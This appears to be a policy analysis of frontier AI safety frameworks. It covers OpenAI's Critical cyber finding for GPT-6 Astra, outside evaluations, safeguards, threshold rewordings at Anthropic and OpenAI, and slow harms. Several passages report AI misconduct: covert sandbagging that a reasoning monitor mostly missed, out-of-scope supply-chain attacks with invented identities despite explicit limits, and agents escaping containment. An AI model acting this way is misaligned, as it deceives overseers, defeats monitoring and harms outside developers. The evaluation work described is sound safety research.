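The expert-led assessments on real software probably mattered most to OpenAI's judgement. The company's security experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had its targets' source code, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are helpers it can direct. It broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights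 to full control within 12 hours.

These results nearly meet the first condition. A small amount of human intervention was still needed, because someone had to notice that the browser was the wrong build and set a new task. OpenAI describes two targets and doesn't state how many others it tried. Its accounts of the operating-system attack also differ, since the 1 September post describes several flaws combined into one attack, while the system card describes Astra using a single flaw. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, but readers can't tell which account is correct.

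OpenAI reasonably withholds the product names because the flaws may still be unfixed. It has reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. Once they publish fixes, OpenAI could name the products, and outsiders could check its account of how severe the flaws were.

### What outside testers found

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for offensive capability, supplied results for the system card and published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published two sets of cyber results after the release. The first came on 28 September, according to AISI's list of posts, and the second on 1 December.

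| Test | Tester | Published in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how private programs function without their source code | OpenAI | 3 September | 99.2% solved within four tries | 68.7% |
| Breaking into software like that in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | 3 September | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products | Irregular | 3 September | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
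| Long attacks with many steps | Irregular | 3 September | 9 of 10 at least once | 6 of 10 at least once |
| Attacking out-of-scope software in a simulation, without being asked | AISI | 28 September | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |
| Taking over a defended, simulated company network | AISI | 1 December | 11 of 11 completed runs | No runs |

Irregular's work supports the word "many", since Astra found new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class, Elite. OpenAI reports that Astra broke a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These findings can both be true if OpenAI and Irregular mean different things by "hardened". Under Irregular's stricter usage, Astra arguably met neither condition.

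OpenAI's more cautious reading seems right, given the harm that could follow from wrongly judging the model to be below the threshold. The outside results make advertising a poor explanation for the finding, even though calling a model dangerously capable is good publicity. Those results don't establish exactly where the threshold is.

The best evidence on the second condition came three months after the determination, from Zero Energy, an AISI test network that imitates a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the designers planted no route in and gave the models only an objective. Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short Astra's twelfth run, and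 that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. A set-up error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. Nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' main protections was off, and the systems lacked recent patches. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that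 the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair point about the product's risk, but it doesn't change what the test showed about capability.

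### Why a failed demonstration proves much less

Breaking into a real program through a previously unknown flaw proves that a model can do so, at least against that target and with those tools, and no further evidence can change that. The result doesn't show how often the model would succeed, whether it would get past people watching the network, or how much it would help a human attacker, which AISI did not measure.

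A failure is much harder to interpret than a success. If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after a day, it would have recorded a failure, because the first success took 29 hours. Models can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the capability being tested. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first. The model's performance on AISI's simulated networks was also still improving at the largest budget AISI allowed.

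Small samples add to the problem. If Astra could solve a third of all Elite-type challenges, it would still fail seven out of seven about 6 per cent of the time. The difficulty labels also may not mean much for a model, since Irregular reports that Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges but only 30 per cent of the Medium ones.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, although it can't fake a working exploit. To see whether it could detect deliberate failure, OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a coding test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Astra was following instructions, so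 the experiment doesn't show that it underperforms by choice.

Demonstrations are therefore good evidence that a model is above a threshold but poor evidence that it is below. Exam questions are generally more useful for showing that a model is below the threshold, provided the model is trying. A developer that wants to show that its next model lacks Critical capability will need both kinds of test, and some reason to believe the model tried.

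### Did OpenAI halt development?

For cybersecurity, as for biology, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development, as the framework required. This was less than a halt, and some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August.

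One way to reconcile this with the text is to read the instruction to halt as applying only after a firm determination, which came on 1 September, when the safeguards were already in place. But a company could then avoid the halt by delaying the determination. OpenAI's framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that are only forecast to reach the Critical level, although that passage doesn't mention a halt.

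The other reading is that the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. OpenAI listed new controls in the same post as its first warning, so under this reading the halt might have lasted only hours. In practice, OpenAI kept the large run on hold until the new security requirements were in place, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

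Outsiders can't tell which reading OpenAI used, because the framework doesn't define a Critical standard. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before a new version appeared. When the framework came out, ailabwatch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance and so don't commit OpenAI to much.

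It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, and noted that the framework had committed the company to a pause at this level. But OpenAI tied the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in in its 1 September post. The restrictions of 7 August are the clearest case of a written threshold changing what the company did.

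### Can a reader check that the safeguards are sufficient?

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It considered both the risk that an attacker could misuse the model and the risk that the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. An internal Safeguards Report must assess the residual risk from both. The public summary describes the protections and many of the tests, but gives no estimate of that risk.

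In the most prominent result, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (95 per cent interval 88.4 to 94.4), compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated attackers wrote these prompts to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI ran them on the model alone, without the monitors that protect the released product. The result therefore excludes much of the product's protection. It also doesn't measure how Astra would respond to a determined attacker, who would tailor the attack to Astra and keep trying.

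If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer within 20 attempts. Suppose a monitor then blocked 95 per cent (an invented figure) of the answers that got past the refusals. The attacker's chance would fall to about 8 per cent over 20 attempts, but would be 88 per cent over 500. These are not estimates of the risk, because real attempts aren't independent, OpenAI can ban accounts that keep trying, and an attacker needs much more than one harmful answer to carry out a successful attack. But the residual risk clearly depends on how many attempts attackers get and on whether the refusals and the monitor tend to fail on the same attempts, and a refusal rate doesn't measure either.

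The red-teaming results are more informative because they cover the model and its safeguards together. Four private organisations, which could see the stage at which a safeguard had blocked them, found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. It accepts that any model of this type probably has some jailbreak that works across many requests. These results suggest that the safeguards are hard to break, but readers can't judge how hard because OpenAI doesn't report how long the outside teams spent.

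OpenAI deliberately lets vetted users past many of the refusals. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first, with wider access to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On requests to write a working exploit as proof that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such exploits to help them decide which flaws to fix first. But this access means that part of the residual risk depends on how well OpenAI checks identities and on whether anyone steals a trusted account, neither of which jailbreak tests measure.

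The evidence on unauthorised actions is mixed. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks with a possible shortcut through nearby systems that were off-limits. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. In AISI's September simulation, however, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra invented identities to deceive developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. It still did so occasionally after AISI had explicitly said that only the listed local systems were in scope.

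AISI had switched off the classifiers that are meant to block this behaviour, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation. The conflict with OpenAI's result is still worrying. OpenAI designed its test around the July break-in, so Astra may have become better at avoiding only that failure. AISI published its result more than three weeks after the release, too late to affect the decision.

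If alignment fails, OpenAI relies on monitoring. It replayed the records of the July break-in through its expanded monitoring system and found that the system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay demonstrated the safeguard, although the engineers who built the system already knew about the incident. In a live case in September, a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error, and the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes.

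OpenAI admits that, in the public product, a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. The monitor reads Astra's written reasoning, and Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what appears there. When AISI asked the models to follow a rule about how they reasoned, Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 per cent. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

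Readers can confirm that OpenAI added serious protections and that Astra refuses far more than Sol did. But they have to take OpenAI's word that the remaining risk is small enough, because the company hasn't published how much risk it accepts. Without describing any attacks, it could at least report how many hours skilled testers needed to get a working exploit out of the public version, or how long they tried without success.

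## The AI research threshold and the rewording of thresholds

Developers set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research because they fear that progress will outpace oversight. To judge whether a model has reached it, a company has to compare the actual rate of progress with what the rate would have been without AI. Nobody can observe that second rate, so the company can't test for this threshold as directly as it can test whether a model can break into a browser.

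### Why ordinary tests don't work

The laboratory trial with 153 novices had a control group that worked without AI models. An AI company has no such control group for its research as a whole. It could randomly withhold its models from some researchers and compare how quickly the two groups finish tasks, but time saved on tasks doesn't translate directly into faster progress. If an engineer writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day, then waits a week for chips to run it on, the project finishes less than a day sooner.

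A simple formula shows how much the remaining human work matters. Suppose AI does some share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, one step after another:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work AI does)

If AI does a quarter of the work, research goes about 1.33 times as fast. The pace doubles when AI does half the work, and is five times the original when AI does four fifths. In practice, cheap AI labour might let a company try ideas it would otherwise have skipped, which would raise the speed-up, while time spent checking the AI's work would lower it.

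Companies also lack an agreed measure of progress. The perplexity thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November could in principle provide one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity record to encourage a common measure. But Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepts that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the published figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

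### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), a model reaches High for "AI self-improvement" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI treats this level as an early warning, and the only safeguard it requires is stronger security.

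A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two indicators of this. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is that the model causes an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time an equivalent step took in 2024, and the company can sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies that an equivalent step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

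OpenAI itself calls speed a lagging indicator, and the lag could be large. If the company worked at five times the 2024 pace for three months, it would make 15 months' worth of progress before the rule required it to halt and specify safeguards.

### Anthropic's threshold and its three wordings in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, set the threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. That could mean that AI systems improve twice as fast overall, or that researchers get twice as much done. Researchers who work twice as fast may not double the overall rate of progress, because they may still have to wait for chips.

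Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated history of the policy online, and it records that readers noticed the ambiguity. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect from 2 April, the company chose overall improvement and gave two ways to cross the threshold:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of being competitive.
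- It observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

A footnote explains what doubling means. If compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a company has doubled its pace only if it gains that much in one year. An eighteenfold gain in one year would be a speed-up of only about 30 per cent.

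Anthropic's history page describes the rewording as a clearer definition that doesn't significantly change the policy's substance. The change log in version 3.1 refers to "some substantive changes", which seems more accurate. The baseline used to be the pace of 2018 to 2024, which outsiders can study. It became an estimate of what the pace would be without AI, and the company holds most of the data for that estimate.

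Since version 3.4 took effect in July, Anthropic has also required the pace to be double the fastest it has observed, over at least three generations of models, without significant AI contributions. Further acceleration must now seem "likely" rather than just possible. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic says it wanted to settle whether steady or slowing progress should count if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. It decided that it shouldn't, because the trend might continue unchanged, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

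That reason is sensible if speed is the only danger, but Anthropic's recommendations for this threshold also warn that AI systems might by then do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. This danger depends on how much of the work AI does, regardless of how fast research moves. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, which should cover part of the problem.

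### The same numbers under each wording

Invented figures can show how much the wording matters. Suppose AI improved by an average of 10 points a year on some agreed scale between 2018 and 2024. Suppose also that its fastest extended pace without much help from AI was 14 points a year, which was also its pace in 2024. Version 3.0 then requires 20 points a year. Version 3.1 requires twice the estimated pace without AI, and version 3.4 requires both that and at least 28 points a year. OpenAI's speed indicator requires 70 points a year. The table assumes that each definition's other conditions are met.

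| Case | Pace now | Estimated pace without AI | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 | OpenAI's speed indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 14 | 6 | No | Crossed | No | No |
| Faster because of AI | 22 | 10 | Crossed | Crossed | No | No |
| Much faster because of AI | 30 | 12 | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed | No |
| Much faster because of more chips | 30 | 25 | Unclear | No | No | No |

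In the second case, Anthropic would have been over its threshold in June and under it in July, although only the wording had changed. The June result is also sensitive to the estimated pace without AI. If Anthropic had put that pace at 12 instead of 10, the bar under version 3.1 would have been 24 and Anthropic would not have been over the threshold. Version 3.0 gives no clear answer in the last case because the definition doesn't specify whether the model has to produce the speed-up without extra chips.

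### What the companies report about their own research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision. That figure is for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The company has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

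These findings are consistent. By the formula above, a model that did 26 per cent of the work instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the work it does lead.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

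OpenAI's claim is about an intern, which is defined by the tasks it can do. Anthropic's index measures a share of the company's work, and its doubling is defined by the result of all that work. A company could truthfully report a big rise in the first two and no change in the third. The thresholds therefore differ in how much their wording leaves open to dispute.

| Wording | Reasons to think a model has crossed | Reasons to think it hasn't |
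|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: fully automates entry-level research | Claude leads a quarter of the research, which probably includes much junior work | People supervise it, and a share of all work doesn't show that any job is fully automated |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Researchers may be getting twice as much done | Overall progress hasn't doubled |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | Without AI, progress might have slowed to half its present pace | Anthropic attributes no sustained doubling to AI |
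| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Very few | The pace must also be double the earlier record |
| OpenAI, High | Many copies of an AI intern may help each researcher as much as one mid-career engineer | An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, and it often needs help |
| OpenAI, Critical | Very few | People still direct the research |

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a company post saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". That is probably right, but it doesn't fully settle whether the Critical level has been reached, because research could go five times as fast, which would meet the speed indicator, while people still made some of the decisions.

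Anthropic would have the most trouble meeting the 2025 wording. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold, then called AI R&D-4, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the research that month. The policy then in force required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. It's hard to see how Anthropic could have shown this in August, when Claude led 26 per cent of the research. It didn't have to, because version 3.0 of the policy had removed the threshold two weeks after the February determination.

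### From fixed commitments to Risk Reports

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt, but none for AI research. Version 2.0, from October 2024, added an AI research threshold. It also turned the copying threshold into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing, because the company no longer thought those abilities called for ASL-3 protections. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them first.

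With that update, Anthropic disclosed a few lapses from its first year. It had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. In one domain, it hadn't designed its tests to show that a model was below the threshold by the required margin, and version 2.0 dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that the deadline had led to rushed tests and that nobody could predict the right margin with confidence. Both arguments are plausible, but in each case Anthropic loosened a requirement it had failed to meet.

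Version 2.1, in March 2025, split the AI research threshold into the entry-level one and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger comes mainly from many people getting past the safeguards, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal a model.

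Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

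Two kinds of document replaced the old commitments. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress publicly and to avoid weakening a goal just because it can't meet it. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

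Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither condition is met if Anthropic is level with a competitor whose safety measures are weak. The promise also applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the AI research threshold. So when Anthropic made that threshold harder to reach in July, it also narrowed when it has promised to delay. The same definition determines when some outside reviews become compulsory.

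Anthropic stated in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which any company can do with or without a policy.

The later updates changed less. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews, and version 3.3 reworded the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something from a public Risk Report. However, Anthropic now needs to show the complete report to only 200 employees, whereas all staff with ordinary clearance could read it before. Anthropic explains this change by citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. As a result, fewer people can notice if the public version is misleading.

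### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's first framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. No safeguard now depends on those levels, so removing them was a reasonable simplification. But readers lost a public sign that a model was getting closer to High, because a model that would once have risen from Low to Medium now stays "below High".

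The same revision moved AI self-improvement out of a broader category called model autonomy and made it a separate tracked category. It also removed persuasion from the framework. The change log lists twelve main changes and gives reasons for many of them.

The August 2026 rewrite is harder to assess because the new text doesn't appear to be out yet. According to Constantin, OpenAI says the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. The rewrite comes as OpenAI's models approach or cross thresholds first set out in the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A critic would expect a company to start changing its thresholds at this point.

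OpenAI's announcements so far mostly add safeguards. The company now requires monitoring that samples every token (a word or piece of a word) during reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent in computation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was then "working on a framework to codify these practices", but it is unclear whether that framework is the rewritten *Preparedness Framework*.

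A safety case would put the burden of proof on the developer before each run, even if nobody had determined that the model was over a threshold. This could be stricter than the present rules, or looser if the developer both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

### Learning from experience, or moving the line

Anyone who writes a threshold for a capability that doesn't exist yet will get some of it wrong. Readers found two meanings in Anthropic's sentence about compressing progress, and the company fixed it within six weeks. Leaving the sentence alone would have been worse, because the company could have picked the more convenient meaning once it knew the results. If a bad threshold triggers too early, staff spend time on safeguards against the wrong danger. Some revisions created new duties, as Anthropic's AI research threshold did in 2024 and OpenAI's self-improvement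 category did in 2025.

The case against rewording is that a threshold constrains a company very little if the company can rewrite it under pressure. Companies set thresholds in advance because they expect that pressure later, when a valuable model is ready and a rival is close behind. A threshold can be weakened this way without anyone acting in bad faith. Staff look hardest for flaws in a rule when it is about to hold them back, so they mostly find the flaws that make it too strict. Each correction can be sensible even though together they loosen the threshold.

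Anthropic's AI research threshold fits this pattern fairly well. During 2026 the company dropped the entry-level threshold, ruled out the easier reading of what remained, and then added another condition. The main exception is that version 3.1 also lets the threshold be crossed by replacing all research staff, but this is so demanding that it is unlikely to happen first.

Anthropic's argument about rivals was that the world could become less safe if it alone kept the old pledge to pause, not that the pledge measured the wrong thing. If that is true, it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and already had competitors. The company seems instead to have changed its view of how likely the pledge was to require it to pause.

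### Signs that tell them apart

A dated change log is the minimum, because this dispute would be impossible without one. Anthropic does well here. It dates every version, keeps the old ones online and publishes marked-up comparisons for smaller updates such as 3.1. But it published no comparison for version 3.0, the biggest change, and the policy's own log covers that version in two sentences, with a link to a separate explanation.

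A log shows what changed and when, but the company may have known the results before it wrote its reasons for the change. Outsiders can't tell what Anthropic's staff knew about the pace of research when they reworded the threshold in July. A company could remove most of this doubt by applying new wording only to models it hasn't started testing.

OpenAI passed a version of this test in August, perhaps without meaning to. When it announced the rewrite, it already suspected that Astra had crossed the Critical cyber threshold. Two weeks later, it applied the existing wording and found that the model had crossed. If OpenAI had intended the rewrite to avoid that finding, it would have waited for the new text.

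The best way to check the effect of rewording a threshold is to test the next model or two against both the old and new wording. This takes little extra work, since the company has to gather most of the evidence anyway. For example, Anthropic could state whether its newest Claude can fully automate entry-level research. If it can't, removing that threshold has made no practical difference so far. If it can, the old policy would have required Anthropic to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them.

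There is some evidence that Anthropic was not just trying to avoid the work. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, before version 3.0 existed, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report for Opus 4.6 even though it had found that the model was below the threshold.

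## Slow and cumulative harms that the thresholds leave out

The thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research all concern dangers that could develop faster than anyone could respond. Cumulative harm grows slowly through many small effects, with no single event that causes it. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day might gradually stop seeing friends, without any one conversation causing it. If that happened to enough people, the total harm could be as large as the harm from an attack, yet it would probably never trigger OpenAI's thresholds.

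### Acute, irreversible and cumulative harm

Acute harm comes from one event, such as the release of a pathogen. It can be reversible, as when a port closed by a cyberattack reopens, while some slow harms are permanent.

Cumulative harm also differs from many small misuses. If ten thousand fraudsters each use a model to defraud one person, the losses add up, but the developer can ban each fraudster. When a lonely user comes to depend on a chatbot, nobody is misusing it, so bans and refusals do little.

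| Harm | Example | OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion | "Single incident" condition in the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute and irreversible | A pathogen kills thousands | Met | Met |
| Acute and reversible | A cyberattack closes ports for a week | Met, because people feel the harm at once | Met |
| Many small misuses | Ten thousand separate frauds | Unclear, because each is immediate but only the total is severe | Not met |
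| Cumulative | Dependence on chatbots grows across a population | Met only if nobody could remedy it | Probably not met |

### How the wording excludes slow harm

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, the last of which is "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI explains that once the outcome occurs, people must either feel its severe harms immediately or be unable to avoid them because no feasible remedy exists. A harm that grows over years therefore meets this criterion only if it has no feasible remedy.

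California and New York exclude slow harm more directly, by requiring that all the casualties or damage in a catastrophe come from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same condition. It would rarely help a lawyer to argue that the release of one faulty model is the incident and that every later injury arises from it. The statutes also require one of three kinds of model behaviour, and a user's growing dependence on a chatbot fits none of them.

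### Could a slow harm count as irremediable?

Whether a slow harm counts as irremediable depends on what OpenAI means by the "outcome". Suppose a chatbot contributes to 20 deaths a week, and the company could fix the fault whenever it noticed. If the outcome is each death, it is always irremediable. If it is the continuing pattern, the company can remedy it by changing the model. If it is a total in the thousands, the deaths take about two years to reach that total, and by then nobody can undo them.

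OpenAI doesn't say which of these readings it intends. It is probably the second, since the first would cover almost any product that sometimes contributes to a death. Under the second reading, a slow harm qualifies only if the pattern itself becomes impossible to stop.

Some slow harms could still qualify. If public offices handed most of their decisions to AI systems and lost the staff who knew how to make those decisions, there might be no quick remedy. OpenAI already accepts a similar argument for AI self-improvement. It tracks self-improvement partly because a hard-to-follow acceleration in capabilities is "potentially irremediable", even though the severe consequences would come later.

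The difficulty of measuring these harms is probably the bigger obstacle. The harm from dependence varies with how many people use a model, for what purpose and for how long, so a capability test can't track it closely. Two companies could release equally capable models and cause very different amounts of dependence if only one product sends users reminders to come back.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

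OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion. Its Critical level, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described content persuasive enough to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns these risks instead to OpenAI's Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

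OpenAI dropped persuasion partly because it believes that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also found that persuasion did not fit its criteria, and pointed to the definition of severe harm, but didn't identify which criterion persuasion fails. Slowness can't be the whole explanation, because a model that met the old description of Critical persuasion could presumably talk people into violence within hours. OpenAI also left persuasion out of its Research Categories, where it put nuclear weapons after finding that it couldn't test for them properly.

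Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told them the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said persuasion may be especially dangerous to children and to people living under authoritarian governments. An anonymous safety researcher defended the decision, arguing that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon.

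The anonymous researcher has a point about timing. A laboratory test can show that a model changes people's minds, but changing minds isn't harmful in itself. Goldman and Kahn, for example, mention a study in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. Whether persuasion does damage depends on who uses it and for what, which a developer mostly learns after release. That is a reason to measure the harm later, but OpenAI did not replace the old threshold with one applied after release.

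Usage rules restrict customers, and the Model Spec states what OpenAI wants from its models. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, but said current models don't yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Neither document, as described, gives a level of persuasive ability or observed harm at which OpenAI would withdraw a model. The rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* may not change this, because when OpenAI announced it in August, it discussed monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention persuasion or slow harms.

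### Manipulation thresholds at Google DeepMind and in the EU

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale. This wording doesn't require a single decisive event, so it could cover a model that weakens its users' judgement over months. But because the threshold concerns misuse, it probably excludes dependence that arises as a side effect of a popular product.

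Harmful manipulation is one of the four systemic risks that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk can also consist of negative effects on public health or on society as a whole, and the Act does not require the effects to come from one incident. A slow harm can therefore count in the EU when it would not count in California. Goldman and Kahn report that members of the European Parliament objected when a draft of the code made it voluntary to consider whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

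OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows that the harmful manipulation category may change little in practice. The company defines harmful manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It publishes three risk tiers each for cyberattack, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with these risks.

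### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

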